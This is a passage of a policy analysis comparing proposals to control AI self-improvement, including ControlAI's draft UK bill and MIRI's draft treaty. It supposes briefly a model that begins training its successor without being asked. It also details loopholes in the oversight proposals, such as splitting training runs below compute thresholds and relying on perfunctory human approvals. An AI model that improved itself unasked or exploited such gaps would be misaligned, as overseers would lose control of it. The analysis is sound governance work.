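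The statement makes safety the test, so a manager's signature would not be enough. The proposed authority could also stop a developer from deciding for itself whether it has met that test. But the groups, like the scientists in Venice, did not specify whether a developer must wait for the authority to accept its demonstration before going ahead, so the authority's approval might not be required.

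Governments have been less specific. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under mandatory testing, developers could still decide for themselves whether to let a model improve itself, unless the rules made permission depend on the test result.

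The declaration from a meeting in Paris on 9 November goes into more detail. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine countries signed it, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories cite earlier talks at the G7 and the UN Security Council as groundwork. They commit to safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and the developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Authorities could use such standards to require permission for self-improvement, but the declaration does not mention self-improvement. The power to shut down a model is a form of oversight that stays with the developers.

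Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety thought the declaration was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A treaty on self-improvement without the two leading AI powers would not cover most of the largest developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the year's diplomacy had not brought the two countries closer.

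By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call's signatories wanted by the end of the year. The organisers had also outlined a more modest goal, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states starting talks on a binding treaty. Three days after the leaders published their call in September, AI Safety Connect and its partners were still urging governments to open negotiations. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year, a deadline almost a year later than the campaign's.

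## Prohibition under a national regulator: A Narrow Path and ControlAI's British bill

The Global Call cannot take effect until governments negotiate. ControlAI has concentrated on national parliaments, and between 2024 and 2026 its proposals grew from a plan on a website into a draft statute with criminal penalties. Its position on who may approve self-improvement also changed. In its summary, A Narrow Path (2024) bans AIs from improving other AIs and offers no way to lift the ban. The policy briefs of 2025 keep the ban and add a regulator that grants licences, which raises the question of whether a licence could override the ban. The 2026 bill drops the licences and the regulator, and permits automated AI research if a human approves each stage.

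### The ban on AIs improving AIs

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", covers the national laws, and Phase 1, "Stability", covers the international institutions. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can build very powerful systems and keep control of them.

A Narrow Path includes a ban on AIs improving other AIs as one of its four safety conditions, and a policy in Phase 0 enforces it. The summary and replies that its authors posted online contain no clause for approving exceptions. This is a little surprising because, if researchers learn to build powerful AI safely in Phase 2, someone will have to decide whether AI systems may help with the work. The summary does not assign that decision to anyone.

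The commenter who called the ban either too unpopular or too weak also doubted that it was needed, because they thought the other three conditions already covered most of the dangers it addressed. They preferred a plan that burdened developers less and relied more on rules that take effect once a danger appears.

ControlAI replied that it had limited the ban to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing it themselves. Large language models are found systems because their developers choose a measure of error and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust billions of numbers to reduce that error. A chess program whose rules a programmer typed in is not a found system. ControlAI said the definition confines the ban to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leaves most harmless software alone.

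Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system would count as found, so the ban would still be onerous. This seems right. The definition helps companies that write conventional software, which were unlikely to build superintelligence anyway, but not companies that train large models. ControlAI may be content with that, since those are the companies it wants to restrain. But it replied about how many businesses the ban would affect, when the commenter was more concerned about how heavily the ban would burden those businesses.

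The reply also leaves unclear whether the ban applies when the AI doing the improving is a found system, when the AI being improved is one, or only when both are. Suppose a laboratory runs a handwritten program that tries a thousand training settings and keeps the best. The program is not a found system, but the model it improves is. If a chatbot wrote the program instead, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the program is a found system, because no human wrote it and no optimization procedure found it directly.

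A third commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres would not easily stop progress in algorithms. Researchers can discover a better training method through small experiments and use it in a large run later. This is a reason to keep the ban on AIs improving AIs, since it covers discoveries that rules about computing power miss. But the ban would be difficult to enforce because small experiments are easy to hide.

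### Licences and prohibitions in the 2025 briefs

ControlAI adapted the plan into short briefs for lawmakers. The general version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn each country's AI safety institute into a national regulator. The British version gives this role to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI.

Both versions propose three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and have to submit detailed plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. A data centre or cloud provider operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track its hardware and know its customers. An application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model, with particular attention to changes that enhance the model's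 abilities.

The training threshold is a total amount of computation, while the compute threshold is a speed. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take about twelve times that speed. Anyone doing a large training run in a reasonable time would therefore need both their own licence and a licensed data centre. The compute licence would also apply to far more than the biggest companies, because about 100 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver 10^17 FLOP per second.

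Self-improvement could still proceed below the training threshold. If agents improve a model in ten rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, they use twice the threshold in total, but no single round exceeds it. The briefs don't say whether the regulator would add the rounds together. If the rounds counted as modifications to a licensed model, the application licence might cover them. However, the regulator would automatically approve applications with "no significant capability upgrades". This is blanket approval, and its effect depends on who decides what is significant. If developers decide, they could classify each of the ten rounds as minor.

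Alongside the licences, the regulator would enforce four prohibitions, which apply even to models below the thresholds. They cover superintelligent AIs, AIs without a safety case, AIs that break out of their environments, and AIs that improve other AIs. ControlAI's outline of the regulator's mandate mentions "unauthorised replication", which implies that somebody can authorise an AI system to copy itself. But it refers to "autonomous self-improvement", which implies that self-improvement under human direction is allowed, even without formal approval.

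The prohibition on breakout is stricter about consent, because it can stop a system from accessing outside networks "even with authorisation" if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. The authorisation presumably comes from the developer or the network's owner, since the regulator would have little reason to grant permission and then disregard it. ControlAI's bill therefore lets the regulator overrule a company that consents to something dangerous.

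The ban on AIs improving AIs contains no such language. AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", regardless of who consents. ControlAI says this applies particularly to systems that humans did not write directly. In the 2024 exchange, the ban applied only to these "found systems", whereas the briefs emphasize them without limiting the ban to them. A regulator could therefore apply the 2025 wording to an AI that improves a handwritten program, provided the program counts as AI.

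Because the ban refers to improving *other* systems, only the phrase about *autonomous* self-improvement covers a model that retrains itself. If engineers direct the retraining, neither phrase clearly applies. But if the same engineers direct the same model to help train a different one, they break the ban. ControlAI can hardly have intended this, since both activities could produce the same improvement.

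In its American brief, ControlAI wrote that the ban was meant "to prevent runaway AI development out of human control". A company could cite this to argue that research under close human direction is acceptable, although a stated purpose is not an exception. Any one word in these documents deserves little weight, because ControlAI also wrote in the American brief that nobody should develop an AI system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the opposite of what it meant.

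The better reading is that nobody can license AIs to improve other AIs. The ban would therefore still apply to a company that received a training licence after disclosing that AI agents would design the run. The prohibitions also cover small models that need no training licence, so they don't depend on the licensing system. In the general version, though not the British one, a developer who breaks a prohibition can lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal proceedings. The threat of losing a licence makes sense only if the prohibitions bind companies that hold one.

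The regulator would still have considerable discretion. A board within it would define the thresholds for licensing and could order companies to shut down models. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as improving an AI system. If it decided that an engineer's use of a coding assistant didn't count, most AI companies could continue working much as before. This would have a similar effect to approval, but the regulator could later change its interpretation of the ban without withdrawing anyone's licence.

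### Whether the regulator could be independent

The British brief describes AISI as an "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Many British regulators work at arm's length from a department that funds them, but this department would have an interest in the regulator's decisions. ControlAI could reduce the conflict by specifying who appoints the board and whether ministers can overrule it, which neither version of the brief covers.

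AISI would also have to change a great deal. In the brief, ControlAI pointed out that the government had already promised to give it a statutory footing. More than a year later, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that neither AISI nor any other national safety or evaluation institute in the study had enforcement powers. The institutes ControlAI wants to turn into regulators can test models but can't stop a company from training one.

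The objection is stronger when ControlAI's model is applied to China. China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also an office of the Communist Party. If the party's leaders wanted a Chinese company to automate its research, a regulator would be very unlikely to refuse. Other governments might see this as a reason to pressure their own regulators, since a company held back at home could fall behind a Chinese competitor.

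A possible remedy is to rely less on the regulator's independence from its own government and more on checks from abroad. *A Narrow Path* leaves international oversight to Phase 1, while MIRI's draft treaty would have foreign inspectors from the start. In the meantime, a ban without an approval clause offers some protection, because ministers can't pressure a regulator into granting permission it has no power to give. They could still pressure it to ignore violations or interpret the ban narrowly.

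### The definitions in the British bill

ControlAI published its draft of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 7 September 2026, the day before Alex Sobel presented the bill to parliament, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The official text could differ from ControlAI's draft, but the definition of superintelligence that Out-Law quoted that month is almost identical to the draft's.

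The draft gives its powers to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, and creates no independent regulator or licences. This fits the draft's definition of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system, which is based on national security. Under section 3, an AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that outperformed every mathematician in the world would not necessarily qualify, although it might break the briefs' rule against surpassing human intelligence in general tasks.

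The term "found system" no longer appears. Section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified in advance. This covers large language models without anyone having to establish how their code was produced, so the chatbot's overnight program would be judged by what it can do.

Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself". The draft bill does not use the term self-improvement, but covers it through rules on what it calls precursors to superintelligence. It would monitor one of three kinds of precursor, restrict another and prohibit the third.

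| Precursor | Rule in the draft bill | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, including computing capacity | Suppliers that the Home Secretary designates must record their customers and report their capacity. Every supplier must report suspected offences. | Civil penalty proportionate to the failure |
| Skills: cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against material improvements. The Home Secretary sets the precautions. | Fine, up to a limit in regulations |
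| Accelerants, initially automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally engage in them. | Up to life imprisonment, or for a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Self-improvement comes under the third kind. Section 6 defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research and development. The examples include choosing hypotheses, training and testing models, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. They refer to "AI systems" in general, so they cover a model that trains another model and also one that retrains itself, which the briefs left out by using the word *other*.

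The ban would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations naming automated AI research as an accelerant, which the draft obliges the Home Secretary to do. Those regulations would take effect unless parliament voted against them. Adding another accelerant would require parliament's active approval. The Home Secretary could not exempt a particular company or project.

### What a person's approval would permit

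The definition of material autonomy creates the exception for stages that a person has approved in advance. An AI system acts with material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them beforehand.

Anyone can be that person. The draft does not require them to work for the developer, live in Britain, understand the research, keep a record of their decision or tell the Home Secretary.

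Section 5, on dangerous skills, is much stricter about human involvement than section 6, on automated research. Under section 5, an AI system can exercise a skill "independently" even when people take part, if their involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or if they only supply resources and follow the system's directions. The system would still count as acting independently if a manager approved hundreds of experiments a day without understanding them. But this test applies only "for the purposes of this section", and section 6 has no equivalent.

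A prosecutor could argue that approval must mean a genuine decision, and that a signature on an unread plan doesn't count. A defence lawyer would reply that ControlAI excluded perfunctory involvement one section earlier and could have done the same here. English courts are reluctant to resolve real doubts in a criminal law against the defendant, so the defence probably has the better argument. Parliament could settle the matter by copying the stricter test into section 6. It could also fix a slip in the definition of material autonomy, which is written to apply for the purposes of subsection (3) but is itself subsection (3).

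The threat of prison would give managers a reason to take approval seriously. Under section 22, a person who is partly responsible for someone else's offence is treated as having committed it too. If a company's agents were set up to move between material stages without approval, the responsible manager and engineers could all face prosecution. To use the section's defence, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Beijing statement, by contrast, has no penalties for individuals. But the threat of prison mainly encourages managers to make sure that every stage has a signature, because under the automated research ban a manager who signs everything is safer than one who carefully reviews most stages and misses one.

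No approval would protect a company from the bill's other offences. Section 7 would make it a crime to do work designed to materially improve one of the four dangerous skills, or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing superintelligence. In recklessness cases, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk if the defendant's work had materially improved one of those skills.

A company might have its agents train a successor intended for mathematics, with a manager approving every stage, and find that the new model is also much better at breaking into computers. The company would not have broken the ban on automated research, but it could face a charge of recklessness. The prosecution would have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. It would normally be enough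 to show that the company had skipped precautions that the Home Secretary prescribed and that were relevant to the risk. General-purpose models often improve at many things at once, so developers might have more to fear from this offence than from the ban.

The opposite problem would arise if a model began training its successor without anybody asking it to. The automated research offence applies only to people who act *intentionally*, and nobody would have done so here, so prosecutors would again have to rely on recklessness. The ban therefore fits deliberately automated research much better than unexpected self-improvement.

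An offence under the bill also requires a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps to take place in the United Kingdom. The bill would not cover a company that moved its entire project abroad. It might cover one that rented American data centres but managed the research from London, because the court could consider where the company made "governance, approval or funding decisions". A London manager's approvals could therefore help bring a project under British law, though the same approvals could also take it outside the ban on automated research.

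These prohibitions bind the Crown, so they apply equally to government projects. A minister could not cite national security to authorise a state laboratory to automate its research. Like a company, the laboratory would need a person to approve each material stage.

### Who could stop the research

The Home Secretary could order a company to stop automated research, even if a manager had approved every stage, but could not license it. The draft provides two main ways to order a stop.

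The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that a company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice would state how long it lasted, and the draft sets no maximum. An emergency direction would not require a breach, but the Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that one of the dangerous skills in a company's system had reached or was approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the evidence and explaining the decision to parliament.

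These are powers of oversight rather than approval, because a company may carry on if the Home Secretary does nothing and may resume without permission when a notice expires. In practice, a company that had received a suspension notice would probably ask officials what they would accept before starting again, and their answer would work as informal approval. The draft has no provision on whether the company could rely on that answer if the Home Secretary later changed course.

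The emergency power also has a gap, because it depends on a dangerous skill and self-improvement is not on the list. If a model were rapidly improving its own training but had not yet become much better at hacking or manipulation, the Home Secretary might have to wait or look for a likely breach of the law. The Home Secretary could add self-improvement to the list with parliament's approval. That would also bring in the stricter test of human involvement, so a perfunctory signature would no longer count as involvement for that skill.

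The Home Secretary could send inspectors to a company's premises. They could demand access to its AI systems and test them without letting the company watch or record the tests. The Home Secretary could also delegate enforcement to a public authority, and AISI would be an obvious candidate. But the Home Secretary would remain responsible and could still use those powers directly, so AISI would not become the independent regulator that ControlAI proposed in 2025.

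The draft contains no right of appeal against a suspension notice, an emergency direction or a civil penalty. A company could ask for judicial review, in which judges consider whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably. This would give it some protection, because the Home Secretary must have reasonable grounds for acting. But the judges would not normally decide for themselves whether the research was too dangerous, so a company could lose even if its experts were right about the science.

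Ignoring a notice or direction could lead to two years in prison. The penalties for automated research itself are far higher. A company with an annual turnover of £36.5 billion could be fined up to £3.65 billion, and a court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover, or £5 million, while the offence continues.

After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court must also confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and have them destroyed unless investigators need them. This is the only penalty that would undo an improvement. The draft extends the same penalties to automated research, but it defines the items to confiscate as those used in or produced by work on "an ASI system". A company convicted only of automating its research could argue that it had never worked on such a system, and might keep the improved model.

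### The bill's progress

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government rejected the ban, and MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister to reconsider, according to Stan. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek one.

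Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, for 13 November. They probably did not debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That was a backbench debate, which does not change the law, and Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use it to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence".

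The governing Labour Party's manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised ministers for not yet introducing a bill. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to cover.

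Sobel has supported a different arrangement from the one in ControlAI's draft. Six days after presenting the bill, he spoke as chair of parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had just published a report on AI. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Such a regulator could take over the Home Secretary's powers to inspect and suspend research. ControlAI's draft gives no official the power to approve self-improvement, so the regulator could do so only if parliament also gave it that power.

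## Authorization by an international agency: the MIRI draft treaty

ControlAI's bill lets a company's own manager approve automated research, while MIRI's draft treaty would take that decision away from companies. The treaty bans the largest training runs and gives the final decision on medium-sized ones to an international agency or, in a later version, to inspectors from two rival countries. It covers self-improvement only when the improvement takes a lot of computation or depends on a restricted kind of research.

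### Two versions of the treaty

MIRI published the first version of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* in September 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Members of Congress and others had asked MIRI what legislation would help. The draft is an illustration by people who say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and who call many of their numbers best guesses.

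MIRI announced a fuller version on 18 November 2025, and its May 2026 summary keeps the November rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, condenses the case for the treaty, but the treaty's articles remain in an appendix to the full report.

Both versions ban superintelligence outright. They define it as AI so far beyond humans in cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The versions differ mainly in the central body and how it makes decisions.

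| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body (CTB) |
| Executive Council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Usual decision rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Approver of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The ISIA, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve in writing |
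| Exemptions for larger runs | Two-thirds of the council, for activities the Director-General considers safe | The CTB, unless a council member vetoes them |
| Amendments to the articles | Every party must accept them | The council decides alone |

In September, MIRI had already suggested a treaty between two countries as an alternative, arguing that checks limited to those two could meet their needs while sacrificing the least autonomy and transparency. The November version gives the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, much more control because each can block the other. On the earlier fifteen-member council, each has only one vote, so the other members could adopt a rule that both oppose.

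That veto also lets each country block inspections of its own sites. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs a majority of the council in the September draft and unanimity in the November draft. The November draft makes no exception for the country under suspicion, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese data centre. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the CTB, which must pass everything it learns to both governments.

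### Who approves a training run

The limits on computation are the same in both versions. MIRI's *Article IV* bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and those limits are allowed under conditions, and smaller ones need no approval or oversight. All training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a company could not avoid the ban by continuing to train a large model it already had.

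These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the level at which MIRI would ban training. ControlAI's 2025 briefs would require a training licence only from 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ban level. MIRI would have preferred to limit what a model can do, as the Beijing scientists did, but thinks that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It limits computation instead because computation is easier to measure.

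Under the September draft, a company's government, rather than the company itself, must report a medium-sized training run to the agency beforehand. The government must also provide the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency can ask for more documents and can refuse the run if it does not get enough access. A government could presumably block a project by declining to report it, so the company needs the cooperation of its government as well as the agency's approval, even though the treaty names only the agency as the approver.

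If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the training run may begin. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but governments can appeal against excessive delays to the Director-General or the council. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

A training run in the middle band can start if the agency does not respond, whereas work that needs approval normally has to wait for an answer. This is closer to notification with a right of veto, and it partly resembles agreements that let development proceed until an assessor objects. MIRI's commentary on the September draft describes the middle band as "requiring reporting but not approval", although the article allows the agency to reject a run.

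The November version explicitly requires at least one American and one Chinese inspector to be physically present at the training facility and to approve the run in writing before it starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes such runs as "approved in advance". The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes, and the article does not limit their grounds. For example, a Chinese inspector could refuse an American company's run because a Chinese company wanted to sell the same product.

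In both versions, the central body approves a set of minor changes to the training procedure in advance, and the developer only has to report the ones it makes. If a company's AI agents supervised a training run and adjusted it as they went, they could make any change in the set without waiting for approval, but would need new approval for any change outside it.

### Eleven days and twelve days

Suppose a company has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and gets about 10^15 operations per second out of each. Together they perform 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

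If the company trains a new model for 11 days, it uses 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold for the ban. Under the September draft, the company may have to wait 30 days for permission to start. Under the November draft, it can start as soon as both countries' inspectors have signed.

A 12-day run would use 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ordinary procedure would no longer apply and the company would need an exemption. In the September draft, this takes two-thirds of the council, or ten votes if all fifteen members take part, and the Director-General must consider the activity safe. The draft's examples of suitable activities include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to fit among them. The 12-day model would have only 9% more training than the 11-day one, and the two would probably be hard to tell apart.

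The company might also get permission for 11 days and let the run continue into the twelfth. Its government would then have to halt the run and report it, and the run could resume only with the agency's approval. The September draft sets no special majority for this approval, so if the council made the decision, the default rule would require eight votes out of fifteen, two fewer than for an exemption in advance. This looks like a drafting error, because MIRI is very unlikely to have wanted approval to be easier to get after an overrun than before a run.

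None of these outcomes depends on whether engineers or AI agents planned the run.

### Who can move the limits

Under the September draft, the agency could also make approval unnecessary by changing the limits. Its technical staff propose changes through the Director-General, and the council has 24 hours to reach consensus before it votes. A change needs a majority of the members present and voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could raise or lower the limits for every country in the treaty. Strangely, exempting a single activity requires a larger majority of two-thirds.

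The Director-General can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft does not restrict this power to lowering the limits, although it is hard to think of a security risk that would justify raising them.

In the November version, the CTB can change the limits unless the United States or China vetoes the change. This protects the limits from commercial pressure, because neither government can relax them alone, but it also makes them harder to tighten. If an American laboratory discovered how to train much better models with a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could cut the limits at once, but the American government could let the cut expire a month later and keep the advantage.

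### The presumption of aim

Under Article II of MIRI's draft treaty, AI development that violates the limits in Article IV and that the agency has not explicitly authorized "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The November version has the same rule, with the CTB in place of the agency.

The presumption matters because the treaty lets countries act, with military force as a last resort, against activities *aimed* at superintelligence. Without the presumption, a government could say that its 12-day run was for a translation model, and other governments would have to prove that it was lying. Under the presumption, they need to show only that the run was too large and unauthorized. The article includes no way to rebut the presumption, so the run would count as an attempt at superintelligence even if it really was for a translation model. Any military response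 would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

MIRI's presumption also covers a model that starts training its successor without being asked, because it applies to the development regardless of who started it. The British bill's ban on intentional automated research would not cover this case. If the training run passed 10^24 FLOP, the government responsible for the territory where it took place could not defend itself under MIRI's draft by saying that no human had planned it.

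The treaty's presumption about a run's aim applies only when both conditions hold. It does not cover a run of 10^25 FLOP under an exemption, which exceeds the limit but is authorized, or an unauthorized run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below every limit.

An 11-day run that the government never reported is a harder case. It has no authorization, and it breaks the reporting rule in Article IV, but the duty to report may not be one of the "limits" in that article. If "limits" means only the numerical limits, which is the more natural reading, a developer could skip the approval procedure without triggering the presumption. Its government would still have violated the treaty, but anyone who wanted to use force would need other evidence of the run's purpose.

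### Research below the limits

The company with 1,000 chips reaches 10^22 FLOP in a little under three hours. If its agents keep every experiment to two and a half hours, each experiment uses 9 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval under Article IV. The agents could complete about 3,500 such experiments in a year, using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over thirty times the amount that the treaty forbids in a single run.

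The draft treaty's definition of a training run may cover some of this. It applies to "any computational process" that optimizes an AI's parameters, and its examples include large searches over training settings and repeated self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. A thousand variations on one recipe could therefore count as one large run. It is less clear whether a series of experiments would count as one run if agents designed each experiment after seeing the results of the last. The draft has no general rule for adding up separate runs, and a developer would have a strong incentive to describe them as separate.

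The computation that AI agents use to read results, form hypotheses and write code does not count toward the treaty's limits, because it does not change any model's parameters. A laboratory could use most of its computing power to run AI agents that do research, and very little for training, without coming near a limit.

MIRI addresses this problem in Article VIII, which restricts research regardless of how much computation it uses. In the November version, the article covers any research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The examples include more efficient AI chips, training methods that spread the work across many sites, and better training methods for general-purpose systems, if these would "significantly increase" the systems' capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop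 them. The article does not distinguish between human and AI researchers. If the company's agents found a way to train a general-purpose model with far less computation, their work would be restricted even if every experiment had run on one chip.

The restrictions on research work differently from the rules on training. A Research Controls division classifies restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review, but the article does not require researchers to get the division's consent first. No one may conduct prohibited research, and there is no procedure for authorizing a particular project.

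The division does have a power that resembles approval. It answers researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, and it can move them. Suppose a company asks whether its agents may search for better ways to filter training data. If the division replies that this is unrestricted, it in effect approves such work for that company and every other company with a similar project.

On paper, Article VIII closes most of the gap below the limits. The remaining gap is mainly a matter of degree, since many small improvements might each fall short of "significantly" but add up to a large one. The Global Call's wording has the same problem. It is also unclear whether the article covers agents that give themselves better instructions or tools without any training. MIRI's commentary extends the restrictions to methods for running models, but the example in the article refers only to methods for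 training them.

A violation would also be harder to prove than one involving a large training run, because the presumption of aim applies to the limits in Article IV but not to Article VIII. A government that accused another of allowing forbidden research on small models would have to show that the work would advance towards superintelligence, and experts could argue about that for months.

Finding the research is the greater difficulty. Under the November version, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection and asylum. All of these methods depend on people knowing about the research. MIRI thinks the methods can work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. If AI agents do most of the research, a project that once needed several hundred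 of those people might need only five, who might all be unwilling to talk.

Monitoring the chips would help with large projects. Both versions require countries to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. But 16 H100s can do a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small group could carry out an experiment of nearly that size every week without declaring anything.

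Even in a declared facility, an inspector would have to distinguish agents inventing a new training method from agents doing ordinary programming. MIRI concedes that checking what existing models are working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 it did not consider this urgent, because models then did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That judgement is now out of date, given what the IDAIS signatories in London reported about AI coding in 2026.

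Scher and colleagues write that their agreement aims to stop progress before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, which is why its rules on training are much more detailed than its rules on using models. MIRI acknowledges that a government that adopted the agreement after such systems existed would need much more intrusive checks on their use. The present articles only sketch these checks.

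### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

Many people will object to the concentration of power. Under the November version, two governments control the limits, the exemptions and the amendments, and other countries can only make recommendations. A country that stays out loses access to AI chips, and a member that wants to leave has to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Governments would also gain new powers to monitor researchers and data centres, which an authoritarian state could misuse.

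Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous in this respect, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears governments more than companies, but it does not help countries such as India or Brazil, which would be subject to rules that the United States and China could rewrite without their consent. Such countries would fare better under the September version, since they could win a seat on the council and reject amendments. But the United States and China, whose participation is essential to the treaty, would then have to accept decisions that might go against them.

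The halt, and with it the loss of benefits, might last for decades. MIRI points out that people could keep using existing models and that research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Some critics worry more about safety research. In the online discussion of the November version, one argued that more capable AI systems would be valuable research assistants, and that a ban would slow the work that could make superintelligence safe. MIRI considers relying on AI systems to solve this problem an irresponsible gamble, because the early ones may be untrustworthy and the later ones too dangerous.

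Another participant thought that safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it, and that independent experts could check whether the need was real. The exemption for safety evaluations would allow something like this. Agents that improve general training methods in order to study safety would be harder to approve, since Article VIII would probably prohibit the research whatever its purpose. Neither version sets a test for when the central body should lift the restrictions entirely. MIRI suggests possible conditions, such as a record of solving safety problems over several years, but leaves the decision to future governments.

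The objection most relevant to self-improvement is that better methods need less computation. In recent years, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If this continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 FLOP now, so developers could build models as capable as those the treaty bans today without anyone's approval. Agents that search for better methods could shorten that period considerably.

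A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds suggested that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours. No inspector could watch every H100. The reader concluded that governments should choose a plan that does not depend on enforcing such a limit.

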